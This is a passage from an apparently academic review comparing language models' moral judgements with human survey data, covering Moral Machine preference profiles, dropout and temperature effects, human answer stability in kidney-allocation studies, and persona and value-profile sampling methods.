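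Shrinkage would also explain why Kwon and colleagues found that dropout can worsen the match on age and species. People have strong preferences on both, so shrinking the preferences of a model that already matches them would move it away from the human values. For example, bin Ahmad and Takemoto estimate the AMCE for species at 0.5 to 0.6 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, close to the human 0.6.

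The next table uses an invented model to show how the overall distance can fall while the match on these two attributes gets worse. The model matches people exactly on species, age and the four attributes not shown, but exaggerates the other three.

| Attribute | People | Model | With 25% coin flips | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0 to 0.15 |
| Age | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0 to 0.12 |
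| Number of lives | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.35 to 0.13 |
| Law | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.25 |
| Relation to the car | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.40 to 0.28 |

The distance over all nine attributes falls from 0.70 to 0.45. The losses on species and age are smaller than the gains elsewhere, and squaring the gaps makes the largest ones count most.

Some real models exaggerate in this way. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto report that the GPT-4 family had AMCEs above 0.9 for species and number of lives, where the human values are nearer 0.6. The family's preference for pedestrians over passengers was 0.5, compared with 0.1 for people. Weaker preferences would make models like these more human-like. If a system always spared the young in 1,000 age dilemmas, no elderly group would survive, whereas about 250 would at the human rate.

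With coin flips, however, those 250 would be random. People may have spared the elderly in particular dilemmas for a reason, such as the younger group crossing on a red light. A model can match the human rate without responding to any of those reasons.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

The simplest improvement would be to publish all nine AMCEs for every model, with and without dropout, so that anyone could calculate the cosine and length of each profile. Coin flips leave the cosine unchanged, apart from sampling error, so a clear rise would show that dropout had done something other than add coin flips. The individual values matter too. Libert and colleagues argue similarly about their own measure of moral competence that a combined score is useful for ranking models, but that improving them requires the information in the components.

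A high cosine can be misleading because all nine human values are positive. A model with the same AMCE on every attribute would have a cosine of 0.84, even though it gives gender as much weight as species. Rank correlation would expose this because it compares the order of the preferences, and like the cosine, it is unaffected by shrinkage. But with only nine attributes, two unrelated rankings reach a correlation of 0.6 or more about one time in twenty, so rank correlation should supplement the cosine.

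*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* shows why measures of level and pattern can give different results. It used rank correlation to test whether models responded to changes in a scenario's context as people did. OpenHermes 2.5, a small model based on Mistral, agreed poorly with people on the basic scenarios, which is all a distance alone would have shown, but its judgements shifted in a human-like way when the context changed.

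The coin-flip control needs no new model runs. Researchers can measure the share of a model's answers that change with dropout and subtract the share that change when the model is rerun without it. They then replace twice the remaining share of the original answers with coin flips. If dropout changed an extra 15% of answers, they would replace 30%. If the partly randomized answers and the dropout answers are equally close to people's, random errors would be enough to explain the gain.

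Raising the temperature, by contrast, shrinks weak preferences by a larger proportion than strong ones. Going from a temperature of 1 to 2 weakens a preference with a logit gap of 6 by 9%, but one with a gap of 1 by 47%. This could produce a more human-like contrast between strong preferences, such as sparing humans over pets, and weak ones, such as sparing women over men.

A fair comparison would start from ordinary sampling at T = 1. Kwon and colleagues ran the 18 Qwen and Llama models at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.9. The lower temperature turns an 80% preference into a 91% one, and the top-p filter then removes the other answer. Any preference above about 79% therefore became a certainty, so the version without dropout was close to greedy decoding. At a dropout rate of 0.10, the profile distance fell by an average of 0.18 for these models, compared with 0.10 for the 14 models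 from other families, which ran at a temperature of 0.7 without the filter. The families differ in other ways, but dropout may have partly undone the artificial certainty that the Qwen and Llama settings created.

To test for slot bias, researchers can present every dilemma in both orders. A model with a firm preference should spare the same group each time, but one with a strong slot lean will switch groups. Oh and Demberg's results show that this matters even for Llama 3.1 70B. They compared its original answers with those it gave to two reversed versions, one labelled with case numbers and the other with letters. The model failed to choose the same group all three times in 4% of dilemmas that differed only in species, compared with 73% for age and 78% for fitness. Coin flips would fail 75% of the time, so the model's choices on age and fitness were about as unstable as random ones.

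Testing each dilemma in both orders, with and without dropout, would help distinguish the two explanations. Coin-flip answers would push the share of dilemmas where the chosen group changes with the order towards 50%, while a weaker preference for one slot can bring it well below 50%.

Each change in distance needs a confidence interval, which researchers can obtain by repeatedly resampling the dilemmas and recalculating the change. They should use the same dilemmas with and without dropout in each resample, so that the selection does not favour either version. They should also repeat the dropout runs with different random draws.

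### What a perfect match would leave open

A model that passed all these tests and reached a profile distance of zero would match nine human averages, but the same average can result from mild views or from strong, opposing ones. For example, the human AMCE of 0.06 for staying on course could mean that people are mostly indifferent, or that they have firm preferences and are split almost evenly.

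An AMCE also combines how many people hold a preference with how much weight they give it. Suppose 40% of people always spare the young. The other 60% mildly prefer to spare the old, but in 80% of dilemmas they decide on other grounds, such as who is obeying the law, and end up sparing the young and the old equally often. In the other 20%, they spare the old. Overall, people spare the young in 64% of dilemmas, giving an AMCE of 0.28 for youth, although most people would spare the old if nothing else differed.

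Political scientists, who use AMCEs to study voters, have debated this problem. In 2022, Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik argued that researchers often misread a positive AMCE as a majority preference, when a minority with intense preferences can produce one. Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto replied that the AMCE measures a trait's average effect on a candidate's share of the vote, which is often what election researchers want to know. Both points apply to the Moral Machine. The AMCE for youth measures how much being young improves a group's average chance of survival, but not what most people think about age.

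The human profile also averages over countries with different preferences. Awad and colleagues found three broad clusters of countries in the Moral Machine data. The preference for the young was weaker in a cluster that includes many Asian countries, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in one that includes much of Latin America. A model that matches the worldwide average may therefore match none of the clusters. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto call their use of this average a key limitation of their study.

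A matching profile also doesn't show that a model has human-like reasons. In his first study, Takemoto asked PaLM 2 to explain why it had spared less fit people instead of athletes. It often answered that fewer people would die, although both groups were the same size. It gave the same explanation after choosing to save the smaller group. These explanations may not reflect how the model reached its choice, but they cast doubt on whether it understood the dilemma.

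*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) tested whether similar moral judgements go with similar views of a person's motives. In the scenario, a doctor learns that a colleague has billed a health insurer for treatment that never took place. The doctor either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two samples of 125 and 742 people had already rated the doctor's moral character and motives on six-point scales. Wu and Dreher gave the same task to five models, using 200 simulated respondents for each version of the story.

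The models largely agreed with people about which choices showed better character. In the comparison with the smaller sample, average human and model ratings of character correlated at between 0.90 and 0.95 across the four choices. The next table shows how ratings in that comparison changed when the doctor reported the fraud instead of staying silent. "Hostility" is the motive of wanting to harm the colleague.

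| | Moral character | Duty | Helping others | Hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.23 | +2.55 | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +3.62 | +2.60 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.21 | +4.95 | +2.15 | +0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.62 | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.93 | +3.52 | −0.38 |

People rated the doctor who reported the fraud as more dutiful and somewhat more hostile, but no keener to help others. Every model rated the doctor as keener to help, and three rated the doctor as less hostile. People who thought the doctor was hostile also rated the doctor's character lower, and this link was significantly weaker in four of the five models.

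The study covers only one scenario, and Wu and Dreher did not register their analysis in advance. Many model ratings were close to the top of the scale, which can weaken the measured links between judgements. The ratings also show only which judgements occur together, not how people or models arrived at them. Still, Wu and Dreher argue that most of the differences would remain if they rescaled the models' ratings to match the human averages, because people and models associate different motives with the same act.

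## Model randomness compared with human disagreement

Repeated answers from one model can match a 70/30 human split, but they resemble the answers of 100 people who each choose option A 70% of the time, not those of 70 people who always choose A and 30 who always choose B. If a researcher asked both groups the question again, about 42 people in the first group would change their answer (2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 100), and nobody in the second would. Whether a model's variation resembles human disagreement therefore depends on how often real people change their answers when asked the same question again.

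### Asking the same people again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, each session had 60 choices, including six that appeared twice in every session. They switched the patients' sides and reordered their attributes to make the repeats harder to notice. Three of the six choices were easy, and the other three were meant to divide people. In one of the harder choices, the first patient had waited seven years, and the second had waited only three but would gain more years of life and had two elderly dependents.

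The 52 people in the analysis departed from their own usual answer at most 1% of the time on easy choices and 12–14% of the time on contested ones. In the smaller study, with 19 people, only one repeated choice turned out to be contested, and people departed from their usual answer about 10% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues report 10–18% in their abstract, but their detailed results support only 10–14%.

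These figures also allow an estimate of how much human variation is within-person. Someone who gives their usual answer with probability $s$ will give two different answers on two occasions with probability $2s(1-s)$. If $s$ has a mean of $m$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across people, the average chance of a change is

$$2(m - m^2 - \sigma^2)$$

The within-person share of the variation is this figure divided by the chance that two randomly chosen people give different answers. It would be 0% if everyone had a fixed view and 100% if everyone had the same chance of giving each answer.

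| Human split | Usual answer given | Two people differ | One person differs on two occasions | Within-person share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72/28 | 88% | 40% | 17% | 42% |
| 63/37 | 86% | 47% | 20% | 44% |
| 53/47 | 86% | 50% | 19% | 39% |

On these three choices, roughly two fifths of the variation came from people contradicting themselves and three fifths from people disagreeing with one another. The true share from self-contradiction is probably slightly higher, because a limited number of repeats makes people look a little more consistent than they are. Of the 82 people recruited, 30 did not answer enough questions to be counted, and those who stayed may have been more careful than those who left.

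The reversal rates are similar in other moral surveys. Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier research on dilemmas in which one person must die to save several, where 8–20% of participants reversed their answer on whether the agent should make the sacrifice. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) found that judgements about such dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two general questionnaires about morality. People's changes of mind were also hard to explain as responses to new reasons.

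So neither extreme population is realistic. A model that chose A in 72% of runs would match the first split in the table, but two of its runs would differ 40% of the time, compared with 17% for two answers from one person. It would be far too erratic to imitate a single person, and as an imitation of the population it would lack the people who consistently hold the minority view.

### Wavering on close calls

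Boerstler and colleagues also tested several explanations for the inconsistency. Haste was not the cause, since people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. For the 53/47 choice, for instance, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual ones. Accidental answers were probably rare. After each choice, the researchers asked participants to confirm which patient would get the kidney, and participants went back to change their answer in fewer than 2% of cases.

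The best explanation was that people waver when the two patients seem almost equally deserving. The researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to each attribute, then added up the weights to score the two patients. On the contested choices, participants whose scores for the two patients were further apart chose more consistently (a rank correlation of 0.54).

The equation they used to estimate the weights has the same form as the one for a language model with two possible answers:

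$$\log\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = \text{score}_A - \text{score}_B$$

The difference between the scores corresponds to the logit gap, so sampling from a model's probabilities imitates fairly well how one person wavers. Imitating a population, however, would require weights that differ from person to person, and sampling the same model again does not change the weights.

A second analysis roughly shows how much people's weights vary. The researchers fitted statistical models to the answers from each session and used them to predict every possible choice between two patients. Models fitted to different sessions of the same person made the same prediction for 80–83% of choices, depending on the type of model, compared with 73–78% for models fitted to different people. Even for an imaginary participant who always followed fixed rules, models from different sessions matched on only 89% of choices, because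 60 answers are too few to identify the rules exactly. The comparison between people probably understates how much they differ, because it pooled all of each person's sessions and so used more answers.

### Human error in the Moral Machine averages

People's inconsistency also affects the human profile that researchers use as a target. The Moral Machine is a conjoint survey, which asks people to choose between options whose attributes vary at random. If people sometimes give an answer they would normally reject, every AMCE moves towards zero, just as it does when coin flips replace some of a model's answers.

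Suppose people have fixed preferences but give the wrong answer with probability $e$. Each measured AMCE is then the true one multiplied by $1-2e$. The error rate is not directly visible, but it determines how often the same person gives different answers on two occasions, a rate of $d = 2e(1-e)$. Solving for the multiplier gives

$$1-2e = \sqrt{1-2d}$$

The reversal rates of 8–20% from sacrificial dilemmas give a multiplier between 0.92 and 0.77. The measured human AMCE for youth, 0.49, would then correspond to an error-free value between about 0.53 and 0.63. A model with an AMCE of 0.6 would look 0.11 too extreme, although its preference might be as strong as people's.

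Matching people's mistakes lowers a model's profile distance just as matching their values does. A perfectly consistent model with people's error-free preferences would have a distance of about 0.1 to 0.3, and adding noise at the human error rate would bring it to zero without improving the model's values. In the dropout experiment by Kwon and colleagues, the distances of the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models fell by 0.15 and 0.16, which is within this range. This does not show that dropout merely copied human error, since both models were still more than 0.5 from people afterwards.

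How much this matters depends on why people reverse their judgements. Few people would want a model to reproduce lapses of attention. But if people reverse their judgements because they are unsure about close cases, as the kidney data suggest, the reversals are part of how people judge, and removing them would make the human profile less accurate. The Moral Machine data cannot show which explanation is right, because hardly any visitor saw the same dilemma twice. Its visitors may also have chosen the wrong option by accident more often than the kidney participants, since they had to click the picture showing the characters who would die.

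### Repeated runs on the kidney questions

The most direct comparison of a model's variation with human disagreement is the kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues. Minority choices made up 17.3% of human answers to the study's 14 questions, but at most 6.2% of any model's answers. A model's minority choices were those that differed from its own usual choice, so the share measures the model's variation, not its agreement with people. The models ran at a temperature of 1 and answered all 14 questions in one conversation, as the human participants had done in one sitting.

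Even for Claude 3.5 Haiku, at 6.2%, more than four fifths of the minority answers came from three questions. On most of the other questions, the model gave the same answer in all or nearly all of its 60 runs.

In an appendix, Dickerson and colleagues repeated the questions ten times at temperatures of 0 and 2. The next table shows how often each model went against its own majority answer, calculated from their results.

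| Model | T = 0 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.7% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.4% | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.9% | 6.2% | gibberish |

Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 did not bring any of these models near the human figure of 17.3%. At T = 2, Llama 3.3 gave the same answer in all ten runs of each of the 14 questions. If each answer had depended on a single token, this would suggest logit gaps of about 8 or more. With a gap of 8, matching an 80/20 human split would take a temperature of nearly 6.

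Some of the results are odd, however. The appendix figures for GPT-4o at T = 1 give 0.1%, not the 3.0% in the main results. Claude 3.5 Haiku varied about twice as much at T = 0 as at T = 1, although a higher temperature should normally increase variation. On two of the 14 questions, six models chose one patient at T = 0, the other at T = 1 and the first again at T = 2, nearly always unanimously. In one of these questions, the patients differed only in how much they drank. The six models picked the heavier drinker at T = 0 and T = 2, although they picked the lighter drinker at every temperature in two similar questions.

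Temperature is unlikely to have caused this pattern. A simpler explanation is that the two patients were swapped, either in the prompts or in the tables, so the reversals may not reflect changes in the models' moral preferences. A swap would not affect the shares above, because they depend only on how often a model repeats its answer.

### Noise in the wrong places

In a separate experiment, Dickerson and colleagues had models choose between patients in all 28 possible pairs of eight patients, who were young or old, rare or frequent drinkers, and healthy or recovering from cancer. At T = 1, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the young, healthy, rare drinker in 100% of that patient's comparisons and the old, frequent drinker recovering from cancer in 1%. At T = 2, the figures were 50% and 46%. The model's choices had become much more varied, but mainly because they no longer reflected preferences that nearly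 everyone shares. Six of the other models kept the same overall ranking of patients at every temperature that gave usable answers.

People's exceptions to their general preferences also follow a pattern. The 289 human participants usually favoured the younger patient, but they might choose the older one if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Both DeepSeek models favoured the younger patient whatever the other attributes were. Added noise would make the models choose some older patients, but no more often in the cases where people do so than in other cases.

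Dickerson and colleagues then gave each model the choices from Boerstler's study, asking every question 30 times in separate conversations. The models matched the human majority on the easy choices. On several of the contested ones, most models consistently chose the patient the human majority rejected. Raising the temperature would not make them favour the majority's choice.

The models rarely chose to flip a coin, and rewording that option made little difference overall. When the researchers replaced it with a statement that both patients deserved the kidney, that neither did, that the two were too similar, or that more information was needed, the models still seldom chose the statement. Claude 3.5 Haiku expressed indecision most often, though much less often than people did.

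At T = 2, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o chose the coin flip almost every time. But they often produced pure gibberish, and the researchers resampled until they got a clear decision. Even the usable replies often contained some nonsense. The coin-flip choices are therefore poor evidence of moral doubt, especially as people spread their indecision across the questions and did not choose the coin flip every time.

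### Imitating one person at a time

If a model could adopt a particular person's views, researchers could recreate a population by running it once for each of many people. Dickerson and colleagues tested this with 132 people who had each made 40 kidney decisions. They gave eight models 20 of each person's decisions as examples and asked the models to predict the other 20.

The examples made almost no difference on average. Without them, the models predicted 54–64% of decisions correctly, and with them 51–64%. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved most, by about 6 percentage points, and DeepSeek-V3 got worse by about the same amount. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions predicted 82% correctly, and a simple decision tree 77%. The decisions therefore contained enough information about each person's preferences for better predictions, but the language models did not use it. An accuracy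 of 82% may be close to the highest possible, because people don't always repeat their own choices.

Dickerson and colleagues conclude that a model's randomness does not approximate the variation among people. Their results support this for the models and prompts they tested. The models' answers were too uniform, and giving a model examples of a person's choices did not make it answer like that person.

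The existing data would have allowed a more direct test of the claim. Each of the 60 runs covered all 14 questions, so the answers can be checked for whether runs differ in the way people do. Among people, someone who gives the kidney to the heavier drinker on one question is probably more likely to do so on another. If a model's runs show no such link, their variation is only noise. A link would be hard to interpret, though, because the model had access to its earlier answers within each run and might have kept its later answers consistent with them.

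### Whether models hesitate where people divide

A model's answers can vary too little overall and still vary more on the questions that divide people. In that case, the model's uncertainty would contain information about human disagreement, and researchers could amplify that signal.

The evidence from explicit moral dilemmas is discouraging. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* sorted 20 scenarios into three groups by the share of people who chose the action that breaks a moral rule (more than 60%, less than 40%, or in between, which counted as ambiguous). It sorted the scenarios in the same way using each model's answers. For the best-matching model from each of six developers, between 35% and 65% of the scenarios fell in the same group as they did for people. GPT-4o mini matched on 13 of the 20 scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 10.

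A model that gives a firm answer to every scenario cannot match human disagreement on the ambiguous ones, whatever its values. Models also seem to be getting more consistent in their answers. The study drew its scenarios from the set that Scherrer and colleagues used in 2023, when most models were uncertain about them. Among the 22 models in the newer study, most developers' recent models followed the moral rule more consistently than older ones.

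The three groups are a crude measure, however, because each of the 132 participants saw only one of up to four versions of a scenario. If the survey spread them evenly, about 33 people judged each version. With so few people, a scenario that divides the public exactly in half would fall outside the ambiguous group more than a quarter of the time.

Results from general opinion surveys are more encouraging. *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Watson and colleagues, 2025) compared eight measures of model uncertainty with the disagreement among Americans on 38 survey questions. Some measures used the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Others measured how much answers differed across an ensemble, a set of slightly different versions of the same model. Dropout is one common way to create such versions. The ensemble measures and an entropy measure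 limited to the ten most probable tokens tended to be higher on questions where people disagreed more, but the strength of this relationship depended on the model's size. With only 38 questions, the correlations are imprecise.

Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025), in *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with 2,998 questions and ten Llama and Mistral models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They left out the ensembles and calculated uncertainty from a single run. The best entropy measures had a correlation of at least 0.5 with human disagreement in every model, so the models tended to be less certain about questions on which people disagreed more.

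Yet the models were poor at predicting what people thought. Each model's top answer matched the most popular human answer on 27–43% of questions, compared with about 26.5% for guessing. The models and people disagreed about which option ranked higher in about 48% of pairs, compared with 50% for random rankings.

Part of the correlation could also come from the number of answer options, which averaged 3.77 per question. The maximum entropy is 1 bit with two options and 2 bits with four, so both people and models may have higher entropy on questions with more options, even if the model has learned nothing about what people disagree on. Comparing only questions with the same number of options would remove this effect.

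### Why matching entropy is not enough

These two results can differ because an 80/20 split has the same entropy as a 20/80 split. The problem grows with the number of options. Shares of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% can be assigned to four answers in 24 ways, all with the same entropy, and only one of them matches people. A model's entropy can therefore reflect how divided people are on a question even when the model gets the most popular answer wrong.

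A model's entropy is more reliable as a guide to its own behaviour. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models everyday dilemmas from the online forum that Russo and colleagues had used. For 200 of the dilemmas, they sampled 15 verdicts from each model at a temperature of 0.4. They then edited the text without changing the central conflict and counted how often the verdict changed. To avoid using the same data twice, they calculated entropy from 14 of the runs and compared the new verdicts with the remaining one.

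Verdicts that already varied between runs were more likely to change after an edit. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek-V3 in the detailed results, although the abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71. An edit changed the verdict 15–25% of the time when the entropy was close to zero (0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1), and 35–55% of the time when it was 0.4. Similarly, the kidney participants were least consistent when they had only a slight preference.

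The models also seemed about as consistent as individual people, or more so, although the tasks differ too much for a precise comparison with the human reversal rates. In three runs on the same unedited text, GPT-4.1 gave three identical verdicts for 96% of dilemmas and DeepSeek-V3 for 87%. This lack of variety is a problem only when researchers treat repeated runs as a population of different people.

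It is also unclear whether a model's entropy reflects disagreement between people or uncertainty within each person. The survey researchers measured disagreement because they had no reliable way to measure individual uncertainty. In the kidney data, the choices that divided people more were also the ones on which individuals wavered more. But a country can be evenly divided over abortion while most of its citizens have given the same answer for years. A model that answered at random would match that country's entropy but resemble very few of its people.

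## Randomising values, personas or wording, and training for spread

Raising the temperature or using attention dropout makes a model's answers vary, but adds no information about how people differ. Researchers can add that information by giving the model different values or a different persona in each run, or by training it on people's answers. These methods need more human data, and they work only as well as the data explain why people disagree.

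### Drawing values from people's explanations

The largest reported improvement comes from the forum study by Russo and colleagues, who used commenters' explanations of their verdicts to identify the values people appeal to. The models used a narrower range of values. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

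Russo and colleagues therefore developed Dynamic Moral Profiling, which gives the model a different mix of values in each run. They first used a classifier to extract the values from the explanations. This produced 3,783 different phrases, many too specific to be useful, such as "emotional well-being of your brother". Software grouped similar phrases into 73 clusters, and five annotators reduced these to 60 values, including loyalty, privacy and child welfare.

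The next step was to count how often each value appeared in the human explanations. The overall frequencies, $G_0$, served as a starting point for estimating a separate set of weights for each topic. For this the researchers used a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of shares that add up to 1. In a standard fit of this kind, the average weight of value $k$ in topic $t$ is

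$$\frac{n_{tk} + \alpha\,G_0(k)}{n_t + \alpha}$$

where $n_{tk}$ is the number of times the value appears in that topic and $n_t$ is the number of times any value does. Russo and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10, so the overall frequencies count like ten extra mentions. If loyalty made up 18 of 90 mentions in a topic but only 2% of mentions overall, its weight would be 18.2%. In a topic with thousands of mentions, the overall frequencies would hardly matter.

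For a dilemma with 32 human verdicts, the researchers then drew 32 value profiles at random from the topic's weights. Each profile keeps the most prominent values in the draw, such as the top three, and rescales their scores to add up to 1. One run might get loyalty 0.5, honesty 0.3 and family 0.2, and the next might get privacy, fairness and care. The prompt describes the model as a moral evaluator with a personal profile, lists each value's importance from 0 to 1, and instructs the model to judge the dilemma entirely by that profile.

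The average gap between the human and model shares was 22 percentage points with Russo and colleagues' council of models, the best of the other methods, and 8 points with this method. They report this as a 64.3% improvement. On the dilemmas that divided people most, the gap fell from 31 points to 5.

These gaps are remarkably small. With about 32 verdicts per dilemma, sampling error accounts for about 8 points, so the overall result leaves almost no room for improvement. The 5-point gap on the most divided dilemmas is harder to explain, because 32 independent runs on an evenly divided dilemma would miss the human share by about 7 points on average, even if the model's probability equalled that share. The most divided dilemmas may have received at least twice as many verdicts as the average one, or the figure may come from a different calculation, such as one in which opposite errors cancel.

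The data behind the profiles also included the test dilemmas. Russo and colleagues calculated the overall frequencies from all the human explanations in the dataset, and the 2025 version of their paper describes no held-out set. Direct leakage is probably small, because each dilemma supplies only about 32 of the 51,776 judgements and the profiles contain values rather than verdicts. But the result doesn't show that the same profiles would work for another community, whose members may appeal to different values.

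One control suggests that the choice of values matters. When the researchers replaced the 60 values with the six broad ones of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological framework, the method did no better than existing methods, so varying the prompt is not enough by itself. The control doesn't show whether the human frequencies also matter, since 60 specific values might have divided the model's verdicts just as well with invented weights.

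### Why drawing values can do more than temperature

Suppose 60% of people put honesty first and 40% put loyalty first, and a researcher draws one of these values for each run in the same proportions. The table compares the share of "acceptable" verdicts under this method with the share from a model without a value profile. That model's logit gaps in favour of "acceptable" are 3, 6 and 2.

| Action | Honesty first | Loyalty first | Drawing values | No values, T = 1 | No values, T = 7.4 |
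|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a friend who cheated an employer | acceptable | unacceptable | 60% | 95% | 60% |
| Returning a friend's lost wallet | acceptable | acceptable | 100% | 99.8% | 69% |
| Lying to protect a brother | unacceptable | acceptable | 40% | 88% | 57% |

A temperature of 7.4 produces the right split on the first question, but it also makes the model reject returning the wallet in 31% of runs. On the third question, no temperature brings the share below 50%. Drawing values at random gets all three questions right because the values conflict on some questions and agree on others.

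If the researcher kept the same value for a whole run, the answers would also be consistent with each other, as one person's are. For example, a model that approved of reporting the friend would disapprove of lying for the brother in the same run. Russo and colleagues draw new profiles for every dilemma, so their method can match how people split on each one but does not simulate individuals with stable views.

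### Personas

A persona prompt describes a person and leaves the model to infer what that person would choose. Kim and colleagues tested seven opposing pairs of personas, such as older and younger or conservative and progressive, on 10,000 Moral Machine dilemmas. They compared each persona's moral profile with that of the matching human group, which they identified from the website's demographic questionnaire or, for culture, from respondents' countries.

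| Model | Distance with no persona | Average over 14 personas | Closest persona | Furthest persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.71 (older) | 1.16 (progressive) |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.02 | 0.89 | 0.69 (Eastern) | 1.08 (conservative) |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.10 (Western) | 1.32 (younger) |

Personas helped GPT-3.5 and made little difference on average to the other two. The GPT-3.5 result is only weak evidence that the model captures how groups differ, because its distance fell for 13 of the 14 personas, including both members of most pairs. The benefit may therefore come from something all the persona prompts share.

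The personas also exaggerated some differences between people. GPT-4o's conservative and progressive profiles were 0.48 apart, although the political groups in the human data differed only slightly. The conservative persona favoured people of higher social status and the progressive persona favoured people of lower status, while every human group leaned towards higher status. Mixing the two personas would give a mild average preference on status, as in the human profile, but it would come from a political disagreement about status that is absent from the human data.

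Kim and colleagues used only one persona template, which asked the model to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities" and did not mention values. Llama 2 gave a valid answer only 7% of the time as a conservative and 6% as a very religious person, so those two profiles are based on a small and probably unusual selection of dilemmas. The study also tested each persona separately. To reproduce a real population's split on each question, a researcher would mix the personas in that population's proportions.

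Russo and colleagues sampled personas in this way, drawing an age and gender for each run from what the forum's users had disclosed about themselves. The gap between the human and model shares was 0.29 with these personas. It was 0.27 when the researchers also inferred age, gender and political leaning from the other forums the commenters posted in. The gap was 0.25 for GPT-4o mini with no persona.

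Demographic facts may provide too little information about a person's views. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) predicted individual answers to 14 questions in a Taiwanese election survey. Always guessing the most common answer was right 46.6% of the time, and a statistical model given five demographic facts about each person was right 47.0% of the time. Another model, also given the person's answers to 28 other questions, reached 58.3%. Language models given all this information and the overall distribution of answers scored between 47.6% and 52.1%.

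Limited information about each person also reduces the spread. The predictions based on demographics alone had a standard deviation 38% as large as that of the real answers, compared with 72% for the statistical model that also used the other answers. If two people look the same in the data, the best prediction for both is the same common answer. These were political questions, but a persona with only an age and a gender probably has the same problem on moral questions.

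### Changes in wording and context

The easiest way to vary a prompt is to change something that should not affect the answer. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short, unrelated stories before moral questions. The stories were positive (such as a pleasant picnic), neutral (such as getting ready for work) or negative (such as a foul smell). The researchers tested GPT-4.1 and three small open models on short scenarios with two possible actions, presenting the actions in both orders.

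On scenarios where one action was clearly better, negative stories lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing it by more than 30 percentage points on average, the most extreme case. Neutral and positive stories also lowered Llama's probability, and no model did much more than 10 points worse with negative stories than with neutral ones. Most of Llama's drop therefore seems to come from the added text rather than its mood. The stories had no significant effect on GPT-4.1 in two further tests, which asked for judgements of other people's behaviour.

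These shifts are partly systematic, since negative stories generally made the models less likely to follow moral rules and harsher towards others. Shaw and colleagues compare this with psychological experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so, although critics dispute how much such experiments prove. Even if the resemblance is real, it concerns how one person's behaviour changes with mood, so adding random stories would not reproduce the lasting differences between people. It would also make a model less reliable on questions with a clear answer.

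Changing the question itself gave better results in a study of American opinion surveys. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o 100 survey questions with five-point answer scales and 100 personas based on race, sex, age, education, income and party. They ran a sample of the question-persona pairs 50 times each at a temperature of 1, and for 57% of these pairs the model gave the same answer every time. Personas copied from the survey respondents did not improve the match with the human results.

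Jang and colleagues then randomised the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. The total variation distance, which here is the share of answers that would have to change to match the human distribution, fell from 0.46 to 0.36. The method needs no human data beyond the personas. On 20 of the questions, random wording reduced the distance by 0.112, compared with 0.015 for raising the temperature to 1.5.

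Some of this benefit probably comes from spread alone. The higher temperature added much less entropy, but it reduced the distance almost as much per unit of added entropy as random wording did. The new variation was not pure noise, though, because the differences between Democratic and Republican personas moved closer to the real differences between the parties, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68. Random changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect.

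The wording itself may contain no information about Democrats and Republicans. Shuffling the options may simply cancel the model's bias towards certain answer positions, which would make differences between the personas easier to see. Jang and colleagues do not establish why reordering the options changes the model's top answer.

Rewording adds less variation when a model's verdicts are already firm. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, the verdicts of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 hardly varied, with mean entropies of 0.04 and 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.16 for DeepSeek.

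### Asking the model how people would split

Jang and colleagues got much closer to the human results without sampling individual answers. They asked GPT-4o, in a single prompt with no persona, what percentage of people would choose each option. The distance was 0.22, compared with 0.46 when they added up the answers of 100 personas.

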